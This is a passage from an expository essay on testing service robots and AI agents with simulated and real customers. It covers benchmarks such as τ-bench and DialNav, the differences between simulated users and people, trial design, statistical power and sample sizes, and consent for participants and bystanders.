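Cai and colleagues tested Astra in a simulated one-bedroom flat built on these principles. In one run, it opened the refrigerator to put away the milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. The door was shut by the end, so a check of the final state would have missed this. In another run, the robot stood where the open refrigerator door kept its free arm from reaching the bacon. It also kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, until the sink overflowed. These runs are too few to show how often Astra fails.

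If the simulator's clock keeps running while a model generates its response, the same model might score lower when its company's servers are slow. The simulator could instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model produces. This would make the results repeatable, but the delays might not match those of a real robot.

Errors in the simulated physics are a more basic worry. If the designers model a hinge wrongly, a robot may open a simulated door that it could not open in reality, or fail to open one that it could. According to Cai and colleagues, researchers have shown that simulation predicts real results for short tabletop tasks, but not for long household jobs. Judging from images whether a robot has succeeded is also hard to automate. On difficult assembly work, programs reached at most 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

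The resident in this example makes one request, and after that matters mainly because the robot has to finish on time. A customer who changes her mind about the egg would be a much stronger test of how the robot deals with people.

### People in simulated buildings

One way to include people is to record them. For *TEACh* (2021), researchers collected more than 3,000 typed conversations about household tasks in a simulator. One person, the Commander, knew the task, and another, the Follower, carried it out and asked questions. The tasks ranged from making coffee to preparing breakfast and took 131 actions on average, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). When an early pair of programs took over both roles, they completed almost none of the tasks.

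In one test based on these recordings, a model reads the conversation so far and carries out the Follower's next actions. The simulator then compares the result with what the human Follower achieved. The recorded Commander cannot answer new questions, so the model has to guess which cupboard to open even when it would be sensible to ask.

In *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025), a Navigator looks for a room in a simulated house with help from a remote Guide. In many earlier tasks, the guide knew exactly where the traveller was, so even a request as vague as "help" could produce perfect directions. DialNav's Guide has a plan of the house but must work out the Navigator's position from the Navigator's descriptions. A café robot would have the same problem if the missing customer rang to say she was on a bench near some flowers.

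Han and colleagues recorded 2,231 such episodes between pairs of people, for about $7,500. They then trained programs to play both parts and measured how often the Navigator stopped in the right room.

| Condition | Houses used in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Conversation | 27.0% | 11.9% |
| Conversation, and the Guide knows the position | 31.4% | 17.3% |

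Conversation helped in familiar houses but not in new ones. In the new houses, telling the Guide the Navigator's true position added about five points, so poor descriptions or poor guesses about position explain some of the failures. The rest could come from the Guide giving bad directions or the Navigator failing to follow good ones. Putting a person in one of the two roles would help to distinguish these causes. The programs were also small and specialised, so current language models might do much better.

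Amazon went further by letting the public take part in its SimBot Challenge, which *Alexa, play with robot* (Shi, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes. Ten university teams built robots for a simulated office and laboratory. From December 2022, Americans whose Alexa device had a screen could say "Alexa, play with robot" and tell one of the robots to fetch things, while watching through its camera. Afterwards they could rate the robot from 1 to 5, and these ratings counted towards the final rankings, according to UC Santa Cruz (2023). Amazon also measured the share of missions that each robot completed.

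Unlike recorded people, these customers could say whatever they liked. But they had chosen to play a game and didn't need the spanner they asked for. They could also see what the robot saw, so they could steer it round its mistakes, whereas a café customer knows much less about why the waiter has stopped.

The University of Michigan's robot won the challenge, according to UC Santa Barbara's *GauchoAI team takes second place in Amazon’s Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge*. Its makers explain in *SEAGULL* (2023) that they combined neural networks with symbolic parts and turned each request into logical symbols. Amazon had also given the teams more than 10,000 sample sentences to help their robots understand speech. So a specialised machine can win even when real customers use it.

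People can also enter the simulation and share the work. *Habitat 3.0* (2023), a simulator of homes, lets a person control a human figure with a keyboard, a mouse or a virtual-reality headset. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used it for household jobs such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. People completed 93% of the tasks, while the best language models of the time completed 30% when they had to rely on imperfect perception and motor skills.

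A real person paired with a robot run by a language model needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. At those ratios, a job that takes one person 100 steps would take two people about 73, and a person with the robot 110. Counting only finished jobs would have given the robot credit for work the person could have done in fewer steps alone.

### Customers played by language models

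Customer-service tests often involve no people. The best known is τ-bench (from "tool, agent, user"), which has 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). A language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants, such as to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent under test talks to the simulated customer in text, looks things up in a database and must obey the company's rules. According to *Counsel* (2026), a program then compares the final database with the correct version and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

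In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer can act too, so the agent may have to talk the customer through fixing the settings on a mobile phone. This brings the test closer to embodied work, because success depends on what both of them do. The scoring is not always sound. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single right answer.

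Simulated customers can also be hard to serve. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), they speak with varied accents, cough, interrupt and make remarks meant for somebody else, sometimes over street noise. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three voice systems from late 2025 and early 2026 completed 31–51% when callers had American accents and a quiet line, and 26–38% under the harder conditions. The accents alone reduced one system's score by 38% but hardly affected another's.

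Simulation suits this kind of comparison because every system can face the same cough at the same moment. Ray and colleagues divided each call into slices of a fifth of a second and could pause between them, so the program playing the caller had time to decide when to interrupt. However, that program received the agent's words as text, so it could never mishear them the way a customer in a noisy café often does.

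### How simulated customers differ from people

Two studies from 2026 replaced simulated customers with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant had four conversations with a GPT-4o agent, on tasks drawn from a set of 18 about shopping.

Seshadri and colleagues had first run each task five times with simulated customers. They then chose three tasks at each level of success: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. To measure how well these rates predicted the results with people, they used

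error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Comparing only the averages would make the simulation look much more accurate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. Tasks that always failed with simulated customers succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers succeeded only 39% of the time with people.

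Chance may partly explain the surprising results on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance.

The agent also served some people better than others. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the gap was nearly 19 points, though one of the groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A test with a single simulated customer would not have shown the gap between the two groups of speakers.

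Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers. In the failures with people, they blamed the agent alone for only 24.5% and the customer for 62%. The agent may still have done badly in the cases blamed on the customer, because a good shop assistant catches many of the mistakes people make, such as misreading instructions or leaving things out.

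*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on all 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the main agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the customers simulated by general-purpose models were easier to serve than people, and the easiest raised the agent's success rate to 77.8%, overstating its performance with people by 14.2 percentage points.

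The simulated customers tended to provide all the details at once, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In their comparison, 29% of people's messages were short, against 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, against 49% of GPT-4o's. They scored each such habit by

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

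where M is the simulated customer's figure and H is the people's. GPT-4o's similarity is therefore about 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. Zhou and colleagues combined many such scores with measures of task success and of how customers rated the agent. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, the best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

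Using a more capable model did not reliably help, and neither did asking for more human behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to imitate the habits they had found, some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent failed more often with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions badly, so a simulated customer that makes the agent fail more often is not necessarily more realistic.

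The people also often disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, since a customer may believe a refund has gone through when it has not, and a database check may fail an agent that correctly refused a request.

The people in these studies were paid to act out someone else's problem from a written description, and they would have lost nothing if the agent had booked the wrong flight. Simulated customers may therefore differ from real ones by more than either study found.

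### When a trial still needs a café

Which substitute will do depends on what the experimenter wants to know about the robot:

| Question | Simulated café | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it notice an empty chair and start looking? | Good evidence, if people can do it with the same view and controls | Hardly matters, since she is absent |
| Can it hand over a wet bottle? | Weak evidence, because the grip and friction must be right | Weak evidence, because she has to take it |
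| Does it return before she gives up? | Useful only with a running clock | Weak evidence until somebody measures how long customers wait |
| Does it understand different accents equally well? | Good evidence, if the noise is realistic | Can reveal a problem but not rule one out |
| What share of orders would it get right in this café? | Not enough | Not enough |

Developers often need to know only which of two robots is better, but even that ranking can differ between simulated and real customers. Suppose one robot rarely asks questions and another checks anything unclear. If simulated customers provide every detail at the start, the first robot may score 80% to the second's 75%. Real customers leave things out, so with them the second could score 65% to the first's 55%.

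Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with real people on a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the simulation results are more credible. Agreement between several simulated customers is a weaker check, because they may all be too cooperative.

Tests of general intelligence can use a simulator to stage rare combinations of complications hundreds of times, but only real customers can reveal how often each combination occurs and which ones nobody thought to script.

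## How to get a reliable result when people take part

Real customers make a trial more realistic but harder to repeat. If a café robot delivers 60% of its orders one week and 45% the next, the robot may have got worse, or the second week's customers may have spoken less clearly. Researchers in human-robot interaction know this problem well. One team doubted its own study of 42 people and repeated it with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the same robot, and online with 396 people. Most of the original results did not appear again, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive, an apparent effect that came from chance.

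*Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) describes this case and two other failed replications. One of those had only 38 participants and could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers have repeated so few of these studies that nobody knows what share of the findings would replicate.

### Choosing the participants

Suppose a robot completes 80% of orders from people who speak clearly and 40% from people who don't. Its overall score is 76% if nine in ten customers speak clearly, but 60% if only half do.

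Leichtmann and colleagues found that researchers often recruit from a narrow group, such as students or people from rich Western countries. Participants in a uniform group vary less, which makes a difference between two robots easier to detect, but the result may not apply to other people. A uniform sample can also miss differences in how well a system serves different groups. In Seshadri and colleagues' text-based shopping trial, an agent served some groups of speakers much better than others. The organisers of a café trial should therefore decide which customers the result is meant to cover, recruit them in realistic proportions and publish a score for each group.

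Relying on volunteers is another problem, because people who sign up to meet a robot probably like robots more than the average customer does. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) asked its participants three questions about their attitudes to robots before the experiment. The answers to such questions show how enthusiastic the sample was, but the sample still leaves out the people who didn't sign up.

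### What to tell them

The organisers could give every participant the same sentence to say, such as "A small orange juice, please." Each robot would then face the same request, but no robot would have to ask which juice the customer wanted. If participants could order anything, the robots would have to deal with vague requests, but one robot might get more of them than another.

In their editorial *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers try to control their experiments meticulously, while robots in real encounters often fail to detect people's mistakes. A test of general intelligence needs those mistakes, because a script that removes them also removes much of what the test is meant to measure.

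A reasonable compromise is to script the situation but let each customer order and answer questions in her own words. A card might say, "You want something cold that isn't fizzy. When your phone buzzes, go outside and take the call." Testers would use the same set of cards for every robot. Some customers should get no card, so that unscripted situations can also arise.

Every participant should get the same briefing. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) suggests letting a robot run the session, because it can repeat its words and movements exactly, even in another laboratory. A recorded video would provide much of the same consistency for less money.

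All participants should also hear the same description of the robot. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and reported that people's expectations of such models can affect how demanding a task feels, regardless of what happens during it. If the staff tell one group that its robot is new and improved, that alone may change the group's ratings.

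### Practice, help and novelty

People adapt to machines, so a robot's success rate can rise even though the robot has learned nothing. For example, a customer whose robot misunderstood "the orange one" may say "orange juice, small bottle" the next time.

People also repair a robot's mistakes. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), 38 participants worked in pairs to build Lego models with a robot that the researchers had deliberately made to malfunction. When the robot asked for help, the person who had given the last command was most likely to help, followed by whoever was closer. Faults that participants could fix did not seem to lower their ratings of the robot's intelligence or likeability. A trial that recorded only the finished model and the ratings would therefore not show the faults.

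An impatient person can lower a robot's score by stopping it before it has a chance to correct a mistake. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), an online study, points out that someone in the same room might stop a robot that reached for a stapler instead of a water bottle. The robot's score would then depend partly on how long the person was willing to wait.

Novelty also affects how people behave. Leichtmann and colleagues warn that many participants have never met a robot and know them only from films, so the results may not hold once robots become common. Fabio, the robot in the Edinburgh grocery, amused customers at first. Over several visits, practice may raise a robot's success rate while its ratings fall as the novelty wears off, and an average over all visits would not show either change. A café trial should run long enough for some customers to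 return, and should report first visits separately.

### Hidden operators

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls some or all of what a robot does while participants believe it acts on its own. Wang and colleagues found that the method remains common even in studies of robots with language models. Researchers use it to simulate better conversation than the robot can produce, or to avoid a model's unreliable behaviour.

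Having a human operator do part of a robot's work is a sensible way to learn how people would talk to the robot before anyone has built it. In a test of the robot's intelligence, though, the result reflects the operator's abilities as well as the robot's. If the operator types out what customers say, the robot doesn't have to recognize speech in a noisy room. An operator who also chooses the replies is doing much of the planner's job.

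Robot operators also make mistakes. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, a teenager accidentally made a robot say "Wow" four times instead of once, and everyone present laughed. Participants often seemed to enjoy such mistakes, so a clumsy operator can make a robot more popular.

The organisers should record every command an operator sends and give a separate score for orders in which the operator did nothing. They can also openly use human control as a comparison. If a person steers the robot for half the orders and the customers don't know which half, the customers have no reason to treat the person and the machine differently.

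### Deciding whether an order succeeded

Even experts can disagree about whether a robot has succeeded at a simple task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the authors watching, two thought the robot had failed and a third thought it had succeeded.

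They recommend that the person who designed the robot's behaviour write detailed criteria before the trial and that somebody else do the judging, because a stranger is more likely to notice a gap. For the café, the rule might be that the customer is holding the drink she asked for within ten minutes and that no staff have helped.

Two judges should score at least some of the orders independently, but the share on which they agree can mislead. Suppose each judge passes 90 of 100 deliveries. They both pass 85 and both fail five, and each passes five that the other fails. They agree on 90% of the deliveries, which sounds good. But judges who passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

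κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low figure is fair because both judges failed only five of the 15 deliveries that at least one of them failed.

Customers may disagree with both judges about how an order went. *Should robots display what they hear?* notes that participants may treat something as entirely appropriate even though it is technically an error. For instance, a robot might mishear a word and still give an answer that satisfies the customer. The judges therefore need a rule for whether such an order counts as a success.

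Scoring each order only as a success or failure also loses information. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a program that served a pancake successfully in only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but usually failed when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. Scores for partial progress help locate such faults, but they shouldn't replace the success rate, because a customer whose delivery is 80% complete still has no drink.

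Organisers should publish both the total number of successes and the number achieved without help. If a robot delivers 80 of 100 orders, and in 25 of those 80 deliveries somebody moved a chair, repeated a command or pointed out the customer, it delivered 55 without help. Answering a sensible question from the robot, such as "Which juice?", shouldn't count as help.

Average delivery times can mislead if they cover only successful orders. Suppose one robot delivers nine orders in four minutes each and a difficult tenth in 14, for an average of five minutes. Another robot delivers the same nine just as quickly but gives up on the tenth, so its average is four minutes and it looks faster although it did less. Reporting the share of all orders delivered within five minutes and within 15 would avoid this problem.

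A robot can bring the right juice quickly and still annoy a customer by interrupting at a bad moment. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* distinguishes social errors like this from errors of performance.

### What satisfaction measures

When participants rate how well a robot did, they may reward its charm. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had people make an omelette with a humanoid robot called BERT2. Participants preferred a personable, expressive robot to a more efficient one, even though the expressive robot took considerably longer. The results also suggested that people may be reluctant to hurt such a robot's feelings and may even lie to avoid doing so. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* reports another experiment, in which participants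 liked a robot with deliberate faults significantly better than one that made no errors.

A more recent study, *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested a mobile robot and a robotic arm with 59 people. With both robots, people rated a strict version that worked correctly above a polite one that made mistakes. The participants were all aged 24 to 28 and had engineering backgrounds, and the tasks were practical. People may forgive mistakes when little depends on them but not when they want a job done, though these experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

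Customer satisfaction is weak evidence of a café robot's intelligence, because a charming robot may score well for reasons unrelated to understanding its customers. Specific questions help because kindness affects answers to "Did you get the drink you asked for?" less than answers to "How intelligent was the robot?" Customers will also probably answer more honestly if the robot is not the one asking.

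### Comparing the robot with people

A comparison with people means little unless readers know the conditions those people worked under, which researchers often don't report. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline (the score people get on the same task), and only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. For a café test, the testers should also report the participants' training, and the baseline could include both newcomers and experienced waiters.

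The way participants are paid can change how they behave. A person who earns a flat hourly wage has little reason to search the street for a missing customer, while one who earns a bonus for each delivery may leave before the customer has taken her drink. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, participants earned money by betting on whether a robot would succeed, and the researchers decided what counted as success. The researchers acknowledge that the bets may therefore reflect guesses about their standards rather than the participants' own standards. It is fairest to pay people according to the same score that ranks the robots, including any deductions.

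The human group also has to be large enough. Butter-Bench used only three people. If each person tried each task once, as their score of 67% on one task suggests, then their 100% on another means three successes in three attempts. Even if people in general succeeded only half the time, a group of three would still have a one in eight chance of scoring 100%.

### What five runs can show

Five runs of a robot leave a great deal of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, and if researchers calculated such ranges for many experiments, about 95% of them would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works fairly well for small samples:

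(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, p is the share that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two successes in five runs, the interval is (0.784 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or about 12% to 77%, so the robot might be nearly useless or quite good.

Rankings based on few runs are just as fragile. The top two models in Butter-Bench scored 40% and 37%, or 12 and 11 successes in 30 runs each, so one more success for the second model would have produced a tie. Sharrock and colleagues attributed three of the second model's successes to luck, and without them it would have scored 27%.

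Small samples can still reveal very large differences. In the task with the absent user, the models failed all 30 runs and the people succeeded every time. If each person tried once and there were no difference between people and models, the chance that all three successes would come from the people is 1 in 5,456. But the 30 runs came from only six models, and runs of the same model tend to fail in the same way. Counting each model once raises the chance to 1 in 84, which is still fairly strong evidence of a difference.

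### How many trials to run

Before comparing two robots, the organisers should work out how many trials they need. They have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, an acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%) and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists (usually 80%). For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, each robot needs about

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

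The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 40% and 60%, the calculation is (1.386 + 0.583)² / 0.04, or 97 trials per robot. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives 356 trials per system to tell 60% from 70%.

Most studies of people with robots have been far smaller. Leichtmann and colleagues collected these figures from earlier reviews, each covering between 20 and 81 studies:

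| Subject | Median participants per study | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Personal space around robots | 37 | 48 |
| Children's trust in robots | 29 | 47 |
| Robot design at work | 22 | 28 |
| Unease at humanlike robots | 21 | Not given |

*A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) found a higher average of 60 participants per study, but the standard deviation was 75, so a few large studies probably raised the average.

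A small study can be large enough if the effect it measures is large. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) calculated afterwards that, with 25 participants, it had only a 41% chance of clearly confirming one of its hypotheses. The chance was 90% for a different, much larger effect in its follow-up experiment.

Some researchers now calculate in advance how many participants they need. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* calculated that it needed 27 and recruited 32. It took the expected size of the effect from closely related work, which is common but risky. Leichtmann and colleagues explain that small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so a new study that relies on them may also be too small. If the true effect is half the expected size, the study needs about four times as many people.

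### Five orders from one person are not five people

The 97 trials must also be independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Five orders from the same person are not independent, because someone who mumbles will probably mumble every time. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, gives a similar warning about jobs that follow one another in a single run. Each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so counting them as separate observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

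The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the results of one person's trials are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if the robot always succeeds with some people and always fails with the rest. The robot in the earlier example succeeds with 80% of orders from clear speakers and 40% from the others, so an even mix of the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.17.

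From this correlation, ρ, and the number of trials per person, m, the organisers can calculate the *design effect*, the factor by which they must increase the number of trials:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3 and each person gives five orders, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each robot then needs 97 × 2.2, or about 214 trials, and therefore 43 participants. More orders per person help less and less:

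| Orders per participant | Design effect | Trials per robot | Participants per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 214 | 43 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 359 | 36 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 650 | 33 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the organisers need at least 30 participants per robot, however many times each participant orders juice. This correlation is an assumption, and a small pilot study would help to replace it with a measured value.

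### Letting each participant meet both robots

In a *crossover* design, every participant tries both robots. A person who mumbles then makes the job harder for both, so the difference between the robots depends less on who takes part. Suppose again that ρ is 0.3 and each person gives five orders to each robot. If customers who are hard for one robot are equally hard for the other, a total of 14 participants would be enough, compared with 86 split between two separate groups. If the correlation between the results with the two robots is only half as strong, the trial needs about 29. However, a sample of only 14 people could easily miss whole groups of customers.

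If each participant uses more than one robot, the order matters because people improve with practice. Suppose two equally good robots each serve 50% of new participants successfully and 60% of practised ones. If everyone uses the first robot before the second, the second will score ten percentage points higher. If a random half of the participants start with each robot, both will average 55%.

Even when the order is random, one robot might benefit more than the other from going second. For example, the first robot might teach its customers to speak in short, clear phrases, which they then use with the second. The organisers can check for this by comparing only the first robot that each person met, though that loses the advantage of having each person meet both.

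A crossover may also be impossible. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) points out that studies of chance encounters in public almost always need a separate group for each version of the robot, because a robot in a corridor can surprise a person only once. It used online videos to estimate how many people a later in-person study would need. This is an inexpensive way to plan, though people may react differently to a robot on a screen.

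### Fixing the plan in advance

A café trial could measure success, help, time, satisfaction and social errors. If the two robots performed equally well and the five measures were independent, testing each measure at the 5% significance level would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one false positive. A company that published only the measure on which its robot had won could fairly often report an advantage that was due to chance.

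*Preregistration* makes this harder. Before the trial begins, the researchers publish their hypotheses, the number of participants and their planned analysis, including which measure will decide the result. They can still report unexpected findings, but readers will know that they were not looking for them. Leichtmann and colleagues found that few studies in the field had been preregistered, though the number was growing.

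The plan should also state when the study will stop. If researchers run an ordinary statistical test five times during a study and stop as soon as it shows a difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests allow such repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Physical AI* describes a test for comparing robot programs that needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods with the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores for partial progress. These methods must also account for repeated orders from the same person.

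### More than one café

A result may depend on the room where the test took place. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding robot succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the robot failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. At the old success rate, the chance of eight failures in a row would be less than 1 in 4,000.

Orders in one café share its noise, light and layout, so grouping orders by café adds its own design effect. With 50 orders per café, a correlation of only 0.05 between orders in the same café gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Ten orders in each of 50 cafés would therefore be much more informative than 50 orders in each of ten, though also more expensive.

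Researchers have begun to share this work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare seven robot programs. Evaluators set up a scene and task of their choice, then ran two programs in turn from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which. The 612 comparisons produced a ranking closer to that of exhaustive testing than conventional tests on fixed tasks did. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticises the project for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each program.

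A much larger project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in autumn 2026. It ran 5,699 blind comparisons of eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories, and employed up to 30 full-time operators. To check the rankings, the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two kinds of robot, the two rankings agreed on which system in a pair was better roughly 85% of the time. On a third, a cheap robotic arm, they agreed only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

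Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many comparisons a stable ranking requires. About 1,100 were enough to reproduce 90% of the final ordering on average, but reproducing 95% took nearly 4,800. Choosing the most informative pairs of systems, instead of pairing them evenly, reduced the number needed for 90% to between 400 and 500.

Their results also support testing at *held-out sites*, places that the developers have never seen. On one robotic arm, a program ranked last of five without special training, but first after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, which the team had recorded at the test site. The two rankings used different tasks and different versions of the programs, so preparation may not explain the whole change. But letting developers record demonstrations in the café beforehand may well change which program wins.

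Both projects tested how well robots handle objects, and neither included customers. In human-robot interaction, the closest model is a study that three teams ran in Germany, the United States and Mexico, with 47, 51 and 72 participants. The teams shared their hardware requirements, room layout and analysis code. The results supported one of their two hypotheses, but two of the teams lost the data they needed to test the other.

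Nguyen and colleagues' scoring method could be adapted for a café. It gives each system an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, d, and estimates both from the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

In a café trial, the organisers could subtract a third number, c, for how hard each customer is to serve. A robot with an ability of 1 would complete an order of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time for a customer with c = 0, and 50% of the time for one with c = 1. A robot that happened to get difficult customers would then not rank lower because of them. To estimate c, the organisers would need each customer to place several different orders, preferably with more than one robot, because a single failed order doesn't show whether the customer, the order or the robot caused the failure.

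## Consent, safety, cost and law in trials with people

A trial that compares two café robots can easily need 86 participants, and there will be other people in the room who haven't agreed to take part. Before the first order, the organisers have to arrange consent, recording, supervision and insurance, and find out which laws apply. These arrangements also affect the result. Customers who have just read about the robot may speak to it more clearly than usual, and a nervous supervisor can make a delivery fail by stepping in too early.

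### Customers who agree to take part

University researchers normally send their plan to an ethics committee before the trial begins. The committee considers the risks, how the researchers will recruit and pay people, and what will happen to the recordings. It approves a specific plan, so researchers who want to add a harder complication in the second week must ask again. This suits a preregistered comparison, but it makes it difficult to follow Brooks's idea of finding new ways to challenge a robot for years.

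Participants must give informed consent. *Article 61* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by RGPD, lists what people must know before they join a real-world test of certain AI systems. The list includes the purpose of the test, how long their part will last, any inconvenience, and their right to refuse or to leave at any time without giving a reason. They also get a dated copy of their consent.

Some customers will refuse, and nobody knows how the robot would have done with them. If a share *a* of customers agrees and the robot succeeds with a share *s* of those, its success rate among all customers lies between

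a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

If 70% of the people asked agree to take part and the robot serves 80% of those volunteers successfully, its success rate for everyone asked could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how it would have done with those who refused. Taking more orders from the same volunteers won't narrow that range. The organisers should therefore count refusals, which they can do without recording anything else about the people who refuse.

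Withdrawals cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 customers place an order, 72 get their drink and 10 withdraw partway through. The robot scores 80% if the organisers drop those 10 and 72% if they count them as failures. People probably leave more often when the robot is annoying them, so counting withdrawals as failures is usually fairer. If a participant also wants her recording deleted, the organisers can delete the video and keep the count by noting only that order 57 ended in a withdrawal.

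Having a hidden person operate the robot is hard to reconcile with informed consent, because a participant who believes the robot acts alone has agreed to a different trial from the one taking place. One solution is to tell all participants beforehand that either a person or a machine may be in control, and that they will learn which at the end. They can then consent to not knowing during the trial, and researchers can still compare the two.

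An honest explanation of a trial can change how people behave. In the earlier example, a robot succeeded with 80% of clear speakers and 40% of other people. If half the customers normally speak clearly, the robot scores 60%. If a notice about the trial prompts more of them to speak clearly, raising the share to 70%, the robot scores 68% without having improved. This affects a comparison between two robots less than it affects a single robot's score, provided that both sets of customers read the same notice. The organisers could also enrol people weeks ahead and tell them only that a robot will serve them on one of their next few visits, so that the effect of the briefing may have worn off by then.

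### People who never agreed

In a shop or café trial, other customers, delivery drivers and children may be bystanders, meaning people whom the trial affects but who haven't agreed to it. Asking each of them to sign a form is hardly practical when people come and go every minute, so a sign at the door is easier. The Oman Observer reports that a large screen in Andon Labs' Stockholm café displays a description of the experiment. A sign can inform people about a trial, but they haven't agreed to take part just by walking past it.

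The café order makes this harder because the customer goes outside, and a robot that follows her will meet people who have never seen the sign. It may do best to ask one of them whether a woman in a red coat came past, which takes up a stranger's time.

The organisers could allow the robot to speak only to people wearing a badge. This would remove part of the task, because the robot would no longer have to judge whom to ask. Any person steering the robot for comparison should follow the same rule. Closing the café to everyone except participants would solve the consent problem completely, but then people would block the aisle only when following a script.

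### Willison's objection

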